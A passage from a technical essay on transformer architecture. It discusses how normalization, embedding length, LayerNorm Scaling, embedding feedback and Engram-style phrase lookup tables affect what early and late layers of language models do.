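The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and three units in the last MLP that normally moderate the model's confidence no longer had any effect. These units probably work by lengthening the residual stream vector, so that normalization shrinks everything else in it. If so, the original model uses vector length to moderate its confidence, at least just before the output.

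Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, more accurate on the residual stream. Researchers had suspected that normalization caused its errors there, but other nonlinear steps must be responsible.

All these models started from weights trained with LayerNorm. They show that a trained GPT-2 can learn to work without it, but not what the first layers would have learned without LayerNorm from the start.

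### Starting with longer embeddings

Most models have short embeddings partly because of how training starts. A common setup fills the embedding table with random numbers that have a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), where d is the model's width. This gives each embedding a norm of about 0.63 at any width. For d = 4,096, each entry has a magnitude of around 0.01, so the first normalization step enlarges the vector about 100 times.

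Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, argue that this makes training unstable. A small change in the embedding becomes a change about 100 times larger in the sublayer's input, and gradients grow by the same factor on their way back through the normalization step. They derive a limit on how strongly an MLP sublayer can amplify a gradient:

amplification ≤ 1 + σ₁σ₂C / σₓ

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the entries in the MLP's two weight matrices, σₓ is the standard deviation of the entries in the residual stream, and C depends on the layer's dimensions. Multiplying the embeddings by √d, as Gemma does, raises σₓ from 0.01 to 0.63 and the embedding norm from 0.63 to about 40.

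Lengthening the embeddings prevented the sudden jumps in loss that occurred with the standard setup in models of 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In the larger model, perplexity on Wikipedia text also improved from 22.58 to 21.29. Shrinking the gradients on the embedding table while leaving the embeddings short did not prevent the jumps. With 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, training failed for the standard model, while the model with longer embeddings reached a perplexity of 14.47. At a rate of 0.0001, both trained normally, and the standard model was slightly better, with a perplexity of 15.12 against 15.25.

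Starting with embeddings dozens of times longer made almost no difference to perplexity at the lower learning rate. It should have made perplexity worse if the model needed layer 0's output to be much longer than the embedding. The model may not need this imbalance, or it may have restored it during training by writing longer vectors in layer 0, and the perplexity results don't show which. Lengthening the embeddings did make perplexity worse in the *SiameseNorm* test, and Takase and colleagues also found that making them too long reduces performance.

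### Damping the growth of the stream

The stream grows with depth, so late layers change its direction less. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct this with LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies each normalized copy of the stream by 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer number, starting from 1. The factor is 1 for the first layer and 0.29 for the twelfth, so later sublayers receive smaller inputs and tend to write shorter vectors.

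| Model size | Training tokens | Standard perplexity | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. In the smallest model, the variance of the last layer's output fell from about 175 to about 25, which makes the vectors about 2.6 times shorter. Deleting late layers from that model did more damage than before, as expected if those layers had become more useful.

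In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on depth when they trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with the same scaling. With it, the loss was 2.16 instead of 2.18 in the smaller model and 1.97 instead of 1.96 in the larger one. In both, the predictions settled at an earlier layer than in the standard model, and changes to late layers had less effect on later tokens.

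Kapl and colleagues suggest that the benefit of LayerNorm Scaling fades in larger models, but it was substantial in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training length may matter more than model size. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 3 tokens per parameter, while Kapl and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, or about 235 per parameter. *LayerRoPE* also reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling get worse beyond 96 layers. Damping the growth therefore doesn't reliably make late layers more useful.

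Moving the normalization is a more drastic change, and it gives a clearer result about the early layers. Sun, Song and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalization. One was standard. The other normalized the stream itself after every addition, as the original transformer did, which stops the stream from growing. In the standard model, they could remove most layers after the first with almost no loss of accuracy. In the other, the early layers mattered little and the late ones were critical. The two designs reach similar perplexities at this size, 26.73 and 26.95.

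The accuracy test used multiple-choice science questions, a coarse measure for such a small model. But BERT-Large, an older model that also normalizes the stream itself, showed the same reversal. The fragility of the first layers in GPT-2, Llama and similar models may therefore depend on their design and not be necessary in every language model.

### Feeding the embedding back into later layers

In GPT-2 small, later layers hardly seem to use the raw embedding once layer 0 has written its output. If that is true in general, a model that can add the embedding again at every layer should learn to add very little of it.

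The models in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a target loss as fast as possible, have this option. Before each layer, they compute

x ← λₓ · x + λ₀ · x₀,

where x is the residual stream, x₀ is the normalized token embedding, and training sets the two weights separately for each layer. Sebastian Nicolas Müller, who writes as snimu, trained the 16-layer version once in August 2025 and plotted the weights.

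The embedding's weight did not shrink towards zero. In layer 15, the last, it made up almost 80% of the combined absolute size of the embedding and stream weights, and it was also the larger weight in layer 14. The stream's weight became negative in layers 8 and 15, so in layer 15 the model takes the difference between the embedding and the stream. snimu compares this to the word arithmetic "king − man + woman = queen".

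These percentages describe the weights, not the lengths of the vectors. If the stream had length 10 and the embedding length 1, weights of 0.2 on the stream and 0.8 on the embedding would give contributions of length 2 and 0.8, so the stream would still contribute more. The model also has skip connections that carry the stream past some of its middle layers, so the weights don't fully describe how much each layer depends on the embedding.

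A second addition to the same model feeds token information directly into attention. In the first three and last three layers, the model looks up an extra vector for each token and adds it to the value vector. The extra vector had about 10% of the combined weight in layers 0 to 2, 25% in layers 13 and 14, and 45% in layer 15. These weights are again only a rough guide, but they suggest that direct token information is most useful in the late layers, where a standard model has only the token information that earlier layers have preserved.

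Müller says the purpose of feeding the embedding back is not fully clear. It gives the embedding table a gradient from every layer, which should speed up its training, but he suspects this is "not the full story". In a follow-up, snimu reports that mixing two embedding tables with different learned weights at each layer worked better than using one, perhaps because it gives each layer its own version of the embedding. Adding more tables lowered the loss further at each step but slowed training. Replacing the extra tables with one shared table and a separate linear map for each layer worked poorly.

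These results contradict the simple prediction, but only for models that can use x₀ at every depth. Training shapes x₀ for that use, so x₀ may contain information that GPT-2's embeddings lack. The weights could also be large because they helped the model learn quickly, even if the finished model needs them less.

### Looking up short phrases

Suppose a model could look up "Muskegon" in a table instead of assembling it from "Mus", "ke" and "gon". Its early layers should then have less assembly to do. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a table at DeepSeek and called it Engram. At each position, it works as follows:

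1. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same.
2. Convert each sequence into row numbers with eight hash functions. Different sequences can share a row, but they rarely share all eight.
3. Retrieve the rows, join them into one vector, and compute a key k and a value v from it.
4. Compare the key with the residual stream h to get a gate between 0 and 1, α = sigmoid(Norm(h) · Norm(k) / √d).
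5. Add α · v, after a small further adjustment, to the stream.

The gate is needed because a phrase can mean different things in different texts, and because several phrases can share a row. It tended to open at the end of names and fixed phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", where a standard model would finish assembling the phrase's representation.

Cheng and colleagues added the table at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model, counting from 1. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that DeepSeek later used the same positions in a released model. That model's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), counts from zero and gives them as layers 1 and 14.

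The models with and without the table were carefully matched. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for the table, Cheng and colleagues removed some of the specialized MLPs, of which the model uses a few for each token. Replacing these MLPs with the table lowered validation loss from 1.634 to 1.622 and raised scores by 3.0 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

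They used two measurements to see whether the early layers had changed. For the first, they converted each layer's stream directly into a prediction and computed its KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The divergence was lower with Engram, especially in the early layers. This does not show that word assembly finished sooner. A table of two- and three-token sequences is also good at predicting the next token, so it could move early predictions closer to the final ones even if the layers around it did the same work as before.

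The second measurement, centered kernel alignment (CKA), addresses the question more directly. For each pair of inputs, it compares how similar their representations are in one model with how similar they are in the other, so it works even though the two models use different directions. Cheng and colleagues applied it to the last tokens of names and found that the representations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without Engram. They conclude that the table makes the network effectively deeper.

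The layer-matching method exaggerates the shift in the earliest layers. It averages the indices of the five most similar layers, so even two identical models would match layer 1 with about layer 3. This can't explain a shift from layer 5 to layer 12. Still, CKA shows only that the representations have a similar structure. It does not show which sublayers produced them, or that the early attention heads stopped fetching earlier pieces of the word.

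The best depth for the table also fits the account. In a 12-layer model, a single table reduced the loss most, from 1.808 to 1.770, when it was placed just before attention in layer 1. It helped less before layer 0, and progressively less at deeper layers. Layer 1 is also where Llama 2 7B begins to join the pieces of a word. Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker result before layer 0 to the gate, which needs at least one round of attention before it can use context.

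When the table was switched off, the trained model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual questions, compared with 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model evidently relies on the table for facts. But it never trained without the table, so some of the drop may come from the mismatch between training and testing, as when researchers delete a layer.

Other developers have tried variations. According to *FactorEngram* (2026), the STEM design replaces part of the MLP with a lookup for the current token alone, which is close to storing an effective embedding, while LongCat-Flash-Lite adds its phrase lookup only to the input embeddings. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes adding gated phrase vectors to the residual stream, much as Engram does. *Lngram* (2026) reports that a related design benefits mainly from two- and three-token patterns and frees early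 layers for deeper processing.

Two models in *Think Twice* (2026) instead learned to make almost no use of their table. After training, the gate was at most 0.0141, and the table changed the stream by less than 0.85% of its length. The developers removed it before release. The paper gives two explanations: layers 0 and 1 already combine up to four neighbouring tokens with convolutions before the first lookup, which makes the table redundant, and the lookup adds noise. The first explanation is consistent with the idea that early layers and lookup tables can do the same job, but the paper doesn't report a version without the convolutions, which would separate the two causes.

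### Why a better loss is weak evidence

A design change can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the job the account assigns to the changed part. Longer embeddings improved training by keeping gradients small. Feeding the embedding back may help for a similar reason. Cheng and colleagues matched the number of parameters, which rules out the advantage of a larger model, but the table could still be a better use of those parameters without taking over any work from the early layers.

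One way to separate such causes is to add the same pathway without useful contents. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) includes such a control, in which a model is trained from scratch with frozen noise in place of a learned table. In that study, every version with an Engram table produced worse images than the plain model, so there was no improvement to explain, but the same control would be useful for language models.

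Models with the same loss can also work differently inside. Kapl and colleagues grew some models by starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, the best of these reached a loss of 1.96, the same as a model trained at full depth from the start. On one reasoning task, the full-depth model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown model's accuracy kept rising up to its last layer. In both models, swapping single layers did little harm except near the input. The first layers were therefore still sensitive after this change in training, even though the grown model used its later layers differently.

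For Engram, a more direct test would repeat Busigin and Pinter's patching experiment on the matched pair of models. If the table has taken over word assembly, patching the output of layer 1 attention at the last piece of a word should have less effect in the model with the table. That result would show only that the early heads are no longer needed when a table is available. Researchers have to patch the model without a table to establish whether the early heads assemble words there.
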